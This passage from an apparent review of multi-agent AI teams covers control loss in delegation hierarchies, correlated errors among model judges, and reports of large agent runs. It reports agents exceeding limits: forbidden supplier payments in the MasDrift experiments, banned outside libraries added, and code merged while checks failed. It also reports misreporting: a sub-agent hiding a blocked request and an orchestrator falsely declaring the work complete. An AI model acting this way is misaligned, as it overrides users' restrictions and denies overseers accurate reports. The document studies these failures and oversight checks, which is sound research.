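| Intention that survives if *a* = 0.90 | 65.6% | 81.0% |

The wide tree seems better in every row because the table gives both trees the same *a*. But a supervisor with 100 subordinates has less attention for each than a supervisor with 10, so instructions become more general and mistakes more often go unnoticed. If a span of 10 preserves 95% at each step, a span of 100 has to preserve more than 0.95², or 90.25%, to do better overall.

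Agents face the same trade-off because their context windows are limited, so a designer would have to measure *a* at several spans before using the formula to choose one.

Links between members of the same level might limit control loss, especially under supervisors with many direct subordinates. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* reaches this conclusion by deriving control loss from a theory of social influence. The benefit depends on supervisors keeping their influence over subordinates who also influence one another.

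*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models how an organisation can minimise the cost of wages and slow decisions. In this model, spans of control should generally widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy, but if wages are left out, the best span is the same at every level. Agents draw no wages, but someone still pays for the computation each supervisor uses.

Agents also have no careers, so they have no reason to hide bad news from a superior to protect a promotion, as an employee may. Information can still get lost on its way up. Williamson expected control loss even when subordinates fully shared their superior's aims, and agents can leave out bad news without a career motive. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that asked another agent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the agent, which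 did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

Some recent writers have used assumed values to apply the formula to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes, with no measurement behind the figure, that each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, and correctly calculates a loss of 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten.

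*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to control loss. In each of its 600 office tasks, a user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents should check and prepare payments to suppliers but not issue any, although they have the tools to do so. Nobody tries to trick them, so a forbidden payment means that the restriction got lost or that an agent ignored it.

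The researchers ran the tasks through trees with one, two and three levels of delegation, using five different models. On average, agents took a forbidden action in 2.7% of tasks with one level, 11.7% with two and 19.8% with three. The increase with depth matches Williamson's theory, but the formula, with a constant loss of 2.7% per level, would have predicted only 5.3% for two levels and 7.9% for three.

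In the handoff records, more than 70% of the cases in which the restriction weakened or vanished began at the first handoff, whatever the depth of the tree. Deeper trees did not lose the restriction more often, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they instead gave agents more opportunities to act after it had gone. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper trees also had more agents, handoffs and tool use. Even the largest tree had only eight workers.

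A single value of *a* can hide two separate problems, the loss of an instruction and a worker's bad behaviour without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often dropped the restriction when it passed on a task, but in trees made up entirely of Sol, agents took forbidden actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol directed copies of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the figure was 24.9%, although the restriction was lost about as often at the top of the tree. A company that puts cheap workers under an expensive orchestrator to save money may therefore notice that instructions are being lost only when it is too late.

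Williamson's formula also assumes that a worker learns the superior's intention only through the chain. This is realistic in a large firm, where a chief executive cannot brief everyone. Software can attach the user's original words to every prompt, or compare each proposed action with them. When Xu and colleagues added a check that made this comparison, forbidden actions fell with every combination of models they tried, and the share of tasks completed dropped by only 1.6 percentage points. Where such a check works, a loss at one step need not carry over to the next, and *a*^*d* overstates the danger of depth.

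Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn added time to Williamson's model and, based on a simulation, conjectured that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, with or without a hierarchy, in the sense that those at the top no longer have the information to diagnose what is wrong. If this holds for agents, it should matter more for teams that run for months than for teams that disband after one task.

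### Correlated error

Groups can try to catch mistakes by giving several members the same question and taking a vote. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This guarantee does not extend to copies of one model, because they do not err independently.

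Suppose that *n* agents each estimate something, that their errors have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and that any two errors have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average error is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

For independent agents it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be equally reliable:

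*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 agents and *r* = 0.3, this is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. With ten agents it is already 2.7. It can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.33 here, however many agents are added.

The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

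The vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation between the models' errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Kohli also estimated that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the questions, so people's errors are correlated too, but less than the models'.

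*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for checking labels for products in online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.53, even 1,000 agents would be worth only 1.9 independent votes. In Kohli's data, models of the same family were barely more alike than models of different families, and the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Using models from several suppliers may therefore help in some tasks and do little in others. The *SynthAVE* panel, unlike Kohli's, beat each of its members.

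*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the averaging of errors on a common scale and gives the reliability of a plain average only if all the judges' errors vary equally. The formula does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated judgements by one model. It warns against pooling right and wrong answers when estimating *r*, because a model that reliably accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones would then appear to have highly correlated errors.

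Both sets of measurements come from models that judged questions separately, without the tools or long histories that agents have. Agents might make more varied mistakes if they work from different files, but experiments on conformity suggest that they might make more similar ones if they read one another's answers before answering.

The formula applies when several agents judge the same work, as when a supervisor asks several of them whether a translation is correct, or when each level of a hierarchy is supposed to catch the errors of the one below. In these cases, ten reviewers who all approve may provide little more evidence than two independent reviewers would. The formula does not apply to divided labour. If 1,000 agents each translate a different page, the group still produces 1,000 pages.

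Lowering the correlation would then help more than adding reviewers. Kohli calculates that halving it from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5, more than any number of judges could reach at 0.39. How to lower it is still an open question. Keeping only the best model from each family made matters slightly worse in Kohli's test, because the best models failed on the same hard questions. Kohli suggests trying models with different architectures, models trained for a speciality, and panels that include people.

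## Engineering reports from teams of 16 to 10,000 agents

During 2026, engineers ran large teams of agents on projects that would have taken people months or years. Their reports are the best evidence that such teams can work, and several describe in detail earlier designs that failed. Most of the writers built the teams themselves while working at companies that sell the models or the tools.

Five of these runs used from 16 to about 10,000 agents. Three of the five produced proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

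| Work | Agents | Who divided the work | Duration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Each agent chose its own tasks | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | About 2,000 at peak | Planner agents | About a week | Trillions of tokens |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Dozens | The agents, with occasional priorities from a researcher | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens |
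| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | A lead agent and its helpers | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens |
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | Staff between groups; unreported within them | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise the proof | "Millions of dollars" |

### Agents that chose their own work

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

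The team had no orchestrator. Each agent edited its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared repository. It claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Agents usually picked the next most obvious problem. A fresh session began after each task.

After nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

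Letting agents choose their own tasks worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the extra agents were no help.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agent knew which files to examine, and different agents could look for different bugs. Changing only the test made the task nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense.

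A person was therefore still dividing the work indirectly. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the agents' surroundings, and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. One remaining weakness was that programs built with the compiler ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off.

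Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had less success with agents of equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its engineer Lin describes an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. The agents recorded their tasks in one shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, which avoided this queue.

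Lin then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, and an agent's attempt to change it failed only if another agent had changed it since it last read the file. This was more reliable, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy. However, Carlini's agents completed a difficult project without one. They used a different model and had many ready-made tests, either of which might explain the difference.

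### Planners and workers

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several more designs that Cursor tried. In the first, a planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor started workers to carry it out, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Coordination improved, but the slowest worker held up every round, and the plan could not change when new problems appeared.

Lin next combined the planner and the executor in one agent that ran continuously. This agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, merge the workers' changes and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete when it was not. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once.

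In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide that part further. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code, without communicating with one another or knowing about the larger system. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives one report on what the worker did and any concerns or departures from the plan. Planners can therefore adjust as results come in.

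Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's output. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, and Lin removed it because the workers could resolve conflicting changes themselves. Cursor had borrowed ideas from organisational design and distributed computing, but Lin found that not all of them suited agents.

Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). People at Cursor first split the browser into separate streams of work, then ran a tree of agents for each stream on its own machine. Each machine ran about 300 agents, so there were roughly seven trees. During the interview, one tree had 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 workers for each planner.

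When Lin required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other's work. Lin therefore let agents submit imperfect code and found that the error rate stayed small and steady while output peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour.

emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reported that outsiders who tried to build the browser got dozens of compiler errors, and that agents had merged recent changes while automatic checks were failing. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading pages from Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. Both observations could be explained by code that is always slightly broken, because some versions would work better than others. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot and repair it before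 release. Without that step, the number of changes per hour is a poor measure of whether the product works.

The agents also added outside software libraries to a browser that Cursor had wanted them to write from scratch. One installed an existing engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, to avoid waiting for other agents to finish writing one. People could stop a run but could not redirect the agents during it. Lin blamed the original instructions, which had not specified which libraries to avoid. Listing them in the instructions for a later run corrected the problem. A hierarchy with fewer levels would not have helped, because the first prompt lacked the restriction.

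### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which Anthropic published in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof in Lean requires writing out every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. The agents' formalisation contained about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

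DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, duplicated work and stopped collaborating. Prove2Me, the software that solved the problem, stores a proof as a graph in which each statement is linked to the smaller statements it depends on. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove A on the assumption that B and C are true, while two others work on B and C. Any agent can split a statement further or look up which unproved statements are ready to work on.

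The graph replaces part of a manager's job, since no agent has to hold the whole project in its context window. Anthropic mentions no lead agent in this run. Agents chose work from the graph and sometimes passed it to one another. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the project, occasionally told them which parts to finish first.

Lean keeps false statements out of a finished proof, but it does not flag them in advance, so agents can waste time trying to prove them. Other agents therefore usually checked each new statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) that one reviewer missed on the last day. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued for in words. Copies of one model can thus catch each other's mistakes when they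 check in different ways.

Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, so Anthropic's team later recompiled all 29,511 and built them as a single project. Two outside checking programs then confirmed the result.

Working in separate files led the agents to duplicate work. According to an assessment that Claude wrote after the run, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word repeats from other files, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The agents were also poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the tenth day, one agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks. An orchestrator that relied on such estimates could easily assign agents to the wrong tasks.

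In November, Martin's team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. One lead agent had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. Martin gave each agent its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. Agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work in a shared database. They submitted proofs to a common repository, where a program graded them. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained, with encouragement to continue.

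Reports from 999 helpers could have overloaded the lead's context window. The database probably made it workable for one lead to have so many helpers, because they could read one another's notes without involving the lead. The chart of one lead and 999 helpers may therefore exaggerate how much the lead controlled.

The second run took about a ninth of the time, but this does not measure the benefit of having more agents. The 1,000 agents used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved and a list of 59 milestones towards the theorem. The second team also generated a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long, which extra agents alone would not explain.

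### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematicians had long asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the equations do.

OpenAI's staff made the main decisions about how to assign the agents. They launched groups on several famous problems and let the agents in each group send one another messages. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then took around 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a promising sign, moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result.

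Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and included them in new prompts. The successful group received such help. The staff also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the "direction" of OpenAI's mathematicians. Like Martin, OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents.

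OpenAI does not describe how the agents in the successful group divided their work, so they may have formed a hierarchy or worked as peers. It reports that agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If each message had a single recipient, at most about one in twenty of the group's 50 million possible pairs communicated directly. A message posted to the whole group could have reached far more agents. OpenAI reports no coordination failures, which makes its account less useful to other engineers than Cursor's.

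Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

### Three routes to a hierarchy

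The simplest way for a hierarchy to form is for a person to design it. Martin's prompt named the lead, and Lin decided after several failures that planners should direct workers. Lin's final arrangement came from these redesigns, and the agents did not produce it when Lin let them organise themselves. Lin nevertheless suggests that its resemblance to some human software teams is "emergent behavior", because nobody had trained the models to work that way.

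An orchestrator can also build the hierarchy during the run by starting sub-agents as it needs them. In Cursor's final design, a person created the role of sub-planner, but the planners decided when to start one and what work to assign it. The depth of the tree therefore depended on how the agents divided the project. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature called agent teams, in which a lead session assigns tasks to other sessions and combines their results. These teammates can contact one another directly, and the user can speak to any of them without going through the lead.

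A third route is to train a model to delegate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. If the reward depends on how well a whole team performs, an orchestrator can learn when to divide a task and how many agents to use. Developers can train only the orchestrator, or also train the other agents to work together. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has trained its Kimi agent swarm with rewards for delegation.

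Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace structures written into prompts. At the time, the prompt for Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for answering complex questions, specified how many sub-agents to start and roles such as a sub-agent for citations. Epoch AI compared this to telling models to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained them to reason. An agent that can see a task should also be better able to divide it than a developer who has to write rules in advance. Training could also discourage waste, such as starting 50 agents for a simple question.

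The case for group training is strongest when agents can interfere with one another, as when several edit the same code. It is weaker for tasks that need a lot of shared context. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows what fraction of tasks can be divided cleanly. It expects that most economically important tasks can be, but gives no measurements to support this.

Training would also make a hierarchy harder to inspect. A developer can read and change a prompt that sets the number of sub-agents, but can see a learned tendency to delegate only by running the model. OpenAI does not report whether its internal model learned to coordinate during training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 10,000 agents' organisation came from prompts rather than training.

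### Limits of the evidence

These reports describe successes that companies chose to publish. OpenAI spent about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but describes only one result from them, the solution for fluids without viscosity. Other builders have been more cautious. Yan wrote in *Multi-Agents* (April 2026) that teams of many agents writing code in parallel were still not widely used. Cognition, Yan's coding-agent company, had more success when several agents contributed ideas but only one made the changes. The later proofs show that parallel writing can work on a large scale, but not how often it does.

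The reports also rarely compare a team with a single agent on the same job. After Cursor announced its browser, another programmer built a small one with a single agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and could display web pages without outside Rust libraries. This is not a fair test, because Cursor was attempting a much more complete browser and the programmer guided the single agent throughout. But it shows that a working demonstration alone is poor evidence that a project needed thousands of agents.

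Anthropic did compare Claude Research with a single agent, and the team scored 90.2% higher on the company's own test. Epoch AI notes that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of the advantage may have come from the extra computation, and a fairer test would give the single agent the same budget. None of these runs tried changing the structure of a team while keeping the model and the budget fixed, as controlled experiments can.

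Machine-checked proof is unusually well suited to a large team. Lean quickly and reliably checks whether each agent's proof is valid, and a proved lemma stays proved whatever the other agents do. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents working on that theorem also had a published argument to follow, a 1995 account of Wiles's proof. The Navier–Stokes agents had no published proof to follow, but they too could check their finished argument in Lean.

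Anthropic recommends teams of agents for well-defined work with clear criteria for success, but many jobs in a company do not fit that description. No program can confirm that a business strategy is sound or that a report omits nothing important. Even software tests cover only part of what users want, as Carlini warns, so a program that passes every test may still fail in use. A larger team of agents can produce such mistakes faster than people can find them.

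## Experiments comparing imposed hierarchies with self-organised groups

In a controlled experiment, researchers give the same model the same tasks under different structures and compare the results. Experiments can also show whether roles or chains of command appear when nobody asks for them. Most experiments are small; many use four or five agents, and few use more than 100.

### Early experiments

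In 2024, researchers used a system called MacNet to link more than a thousand agents in networks of different shapes. Results improved as the networks grew, then levelled off. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as logistic growth, an S-shaped curve, but notes that no single pattern has held across all tasks. People chose MacNet's connections in advance, so the experiment could not show which ones agents would form by themselves.

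Project Sid, also from 2024, let its agents decide more for themselves. Its simulated characters took on different roles in a shared world without being assigned them. Such roles are a division of labour rather than a hierarchy.

In *S-Agents*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the term "self-organizing" for a group whose leader they had fixed in advance. The agents collected stone or built shelters in the game Minecraft, and only the leader could give orders. The agents planned the work themselves. To collect 100 stones, for example, the leader asked two agents to mine 50 each, and each agent worked out that it first needed wood and a pickaxe. The researchers had rejected a structure in which every agent could command every other, because agents that received orders from several others at once behaved chaotically.

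### Four ways to divide the same task

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) is the most direct comparison of imposed and self-chosen structures. The experiment covered more than 25,000 task runs, using eight models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols (rules about when agents act and what they can see). Four of the protocols range from central control to almost complete freedom. The other four are modelled on biology and are left for a separate paper.

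| Protocol | How the agents divide the work | Calls to the model with *n* agents | Score with 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order. Each reads all the finished work so far, then chooses a role or sits out | *n* | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role to each of the others, and they all work at once | *n* + 1 | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, read the announcements, then decide | 2*n* | 0.510 |
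| Shared | Agents see who took which role in earlier tasks, then all choose at once | *n* | 0.503 |

A separate model rated every answer from one to four on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. The scores in the table come from a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini on the two hardest of four task levels.

One kind of hard task was to plan an organisation's move to a stricter security system. A coordinator might assign the architecture, the budget and legal compliance to three other agents, which would write their parts without seeing one another's. In the sequential protocol, the first agent might describe the architecture, and the second might notice that the budget was missing and add it. A later agent with nothing to add could sit out.

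The sequential protocol kept its lead in groups of 16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875, 14% higher than the coordinator's 0.767. Its advantage was about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina attributes this lead to the information each agent receives. Finished work shows what others have done, whereas an announced intention may change and a record of old tasks may not apply to the new one. In the shared protocol, agents often duplicated roles because they could not see what the others were choosing.

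This result does not prove that the hierarchy caused the worse performance. Agents in the sequential protocol chose their own roles and also saw one another's finished work, while the coordinator's agents did neither. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which a coordinator assigns roles to agents that work in sequence and see one another's finished work. The coordinator also planned only once and never reviewed the results, unlike the planners in Cursor's browser team.

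Freedom alone was not enough, since the agents with the most freedom scored lowest and the best protocol relied on a fixed order chosen by design. That protocol is slow, because each agent waits for all those before it, and it can produce less score per token. DeepSeek's groups scored 0.018 per thousand tokens with this sequential protocol, compared with 0.026 under the coordinator.

### The roles and hierarchies that formed

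Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and groups of 64 invented 5,010. Agents chose a new role for almost every task, and in the groups of 64 more than half of the names appeared only once. Lasting specialities developed in a different set of runs, in which Dochkina gave the agents skill profiles that changed with experience and matched them to parts of the task. An agent probably needs some record of its past work to keep a speciality.

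The hierarchies that formed were shallow. Dochkina measured depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. Average depth rose from 1 with four agents to 2 with 64. It was 1.22 for the easiest tasks, 1.06 at the second level of difficulty and 1.56 for the hardest tasks. These figures are weak evidence that some agents began to direct others, because an agent can build on another agent's draft without taking orders from it.

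Groups without a fixed leader seemed robust. When Dochkina removed the best-connected agent from a group of 32, quality recovered within one round. Every agent could reach every other, so losing one should have mattered less than losing an orchestrator.

Weaker models appeared to need more structure. In groups of eight, letting agents choose their roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that models below some threshold of ability do better with fixed roles, partly because they judge their own competence poorly. Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5's.

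Yet GLM-5 gained 12% from the sequential protocol, in which agents also choose their own roles. It may have failed in the free groups because it could not see enough of the other agents' work. One model's reversal in one comparison is not enough evidence to locate a threshold.

### Teams compared with a single agent

Unlike Dochkina, who compared groups only with other groups, Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested a single agent. They gave it the same total budget as each team, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which removes the advantage that teams often get from extra computation. Their 260 configurations combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five arrangements.

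The researchers tested a single agent and four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Peers debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the parts of the task and checked the results. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its sub-agents could communicate with one another. The effects of each arrangement depended heavily on the task.

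| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the orchestrator's 80.8% gain in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. That task is easy to divide because one agent can read news and regulations while others study company filings and assess operations.

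The steps in a Minecraft plan depend on one another. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished. A team split the task among three agents, for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and the team used up its budget on messages.

The sixth set of tasks, which involved running a computer from the command line, fits the pattern less well. Orchestrators reduced success by 19.2%, while independent agents raised it by 1.7%.

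Across all six, the average success rate was 46.6% for a single agent, 47.7% for peers, 46.3% for centralised teams, 45.2% for hybrids and 37.0% for independent agents. An orchestrator made almost no difference on average, although it was the best choice for one task and a poor one for another. Teams also took more turns, with an average of 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

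Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, compared with 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused relative to a single agent, which counts as 1. They are not ratios of wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of only about 1.2. The ratio of centralised teams' failure rate to that of single agents was 1.0.

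Checking seems to prevent some mistakes. Agents overlooked information established earlier at a rate of 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% under an orchestrator. Peers reduced the rate nearly as much, to 11.2%, by challenging one another. Review may therefore matter more than central control.

### A formula for choosing a structure

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula with 20 coefficients to their results. It predicts a configuration's success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, a single agent's success on the task, and measures of how the team coordinates. Let *B* be the single agent's success rate and *A* the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, each expressed as a distance from its average in standard deviations. Two terms largely determine whether more agents should help:

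0.040*A* − 0.236*AB*.

The sum grows with *A* when 0.040 − 0.236*B* is positive, so *B* must be below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents helps below that rate, but that above it a single agent does well enough for the losses from coordination to outweigh the gains.

The rule agreed with the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. The threshold is less exact than it looks, because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Configurations that share a set of tasks are also not fully independent, and once Kim and colleagues allowed for this, they treated the effect behind the threshold as a tendency, not a confirmed result.

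They also conclude that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools, but their averages only partly support this. Office work had the most tools, 16, yet agents working as peers still did better there than the single agent. Planning in Minecraft had four tools and the largest losses.

The formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations left out when fitting it, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the formula. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole set, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly, so the 87% figure may not hold for new kinds of task.

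It is also much better at ranking arrangements than at predicting how well each will perform. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in success, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. A version that uses only ability, tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little.

### A search for software flaws and a game

In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents organised their own search for software flaws through a shared forum. For comparison, independent agents running the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched parts of the code that the researchers had assigned to them. The self-organised group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 3 per million.

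Much of the gap came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Agents that chose where to search and agents that were assigned parts of the code found mostly different flaws, which is a reason to use both methods.

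Neither method had an orchestrator. In a second experiment, Anthropic varied the amount of hierarchy. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Some prompts told the agents only to form teams, others specified which teams to form, and others put one agent in charge as chief executive.

These prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. With every result this poor, a structure that would have helped a better team may show no effect. All the swarms also had the same forum and code repository, so naming a chief executive changed their instructions but not the tools they used to work together.

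The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 code changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Claude Opus 4.6, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged changes often and did real work on shared files. Agents running a better model can therefore avoid conflict either by cooperating or by hardly working together, and a count of merged changes cannot distinguish the two.

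### Coordination through a shared environment

Agents can also coordinate without a leader or any messages, by reacting to what others leave in a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy and first described it in termites building nests. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would do this without knowing that other agents were there.

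In one run, an agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither knew the other's number. Two more agents had unrelated problems. All four could save and read notes in a store that their prompts described as a place for their own intermediate results.

In all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's note, and in 48 both agents gave the right product. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents also read one another's notes in every valid run, but agents using the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50 and those using Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Coordination depended largely on whether agents wrote down their results and checked the store again, and did not simply increase with the model's size or price.

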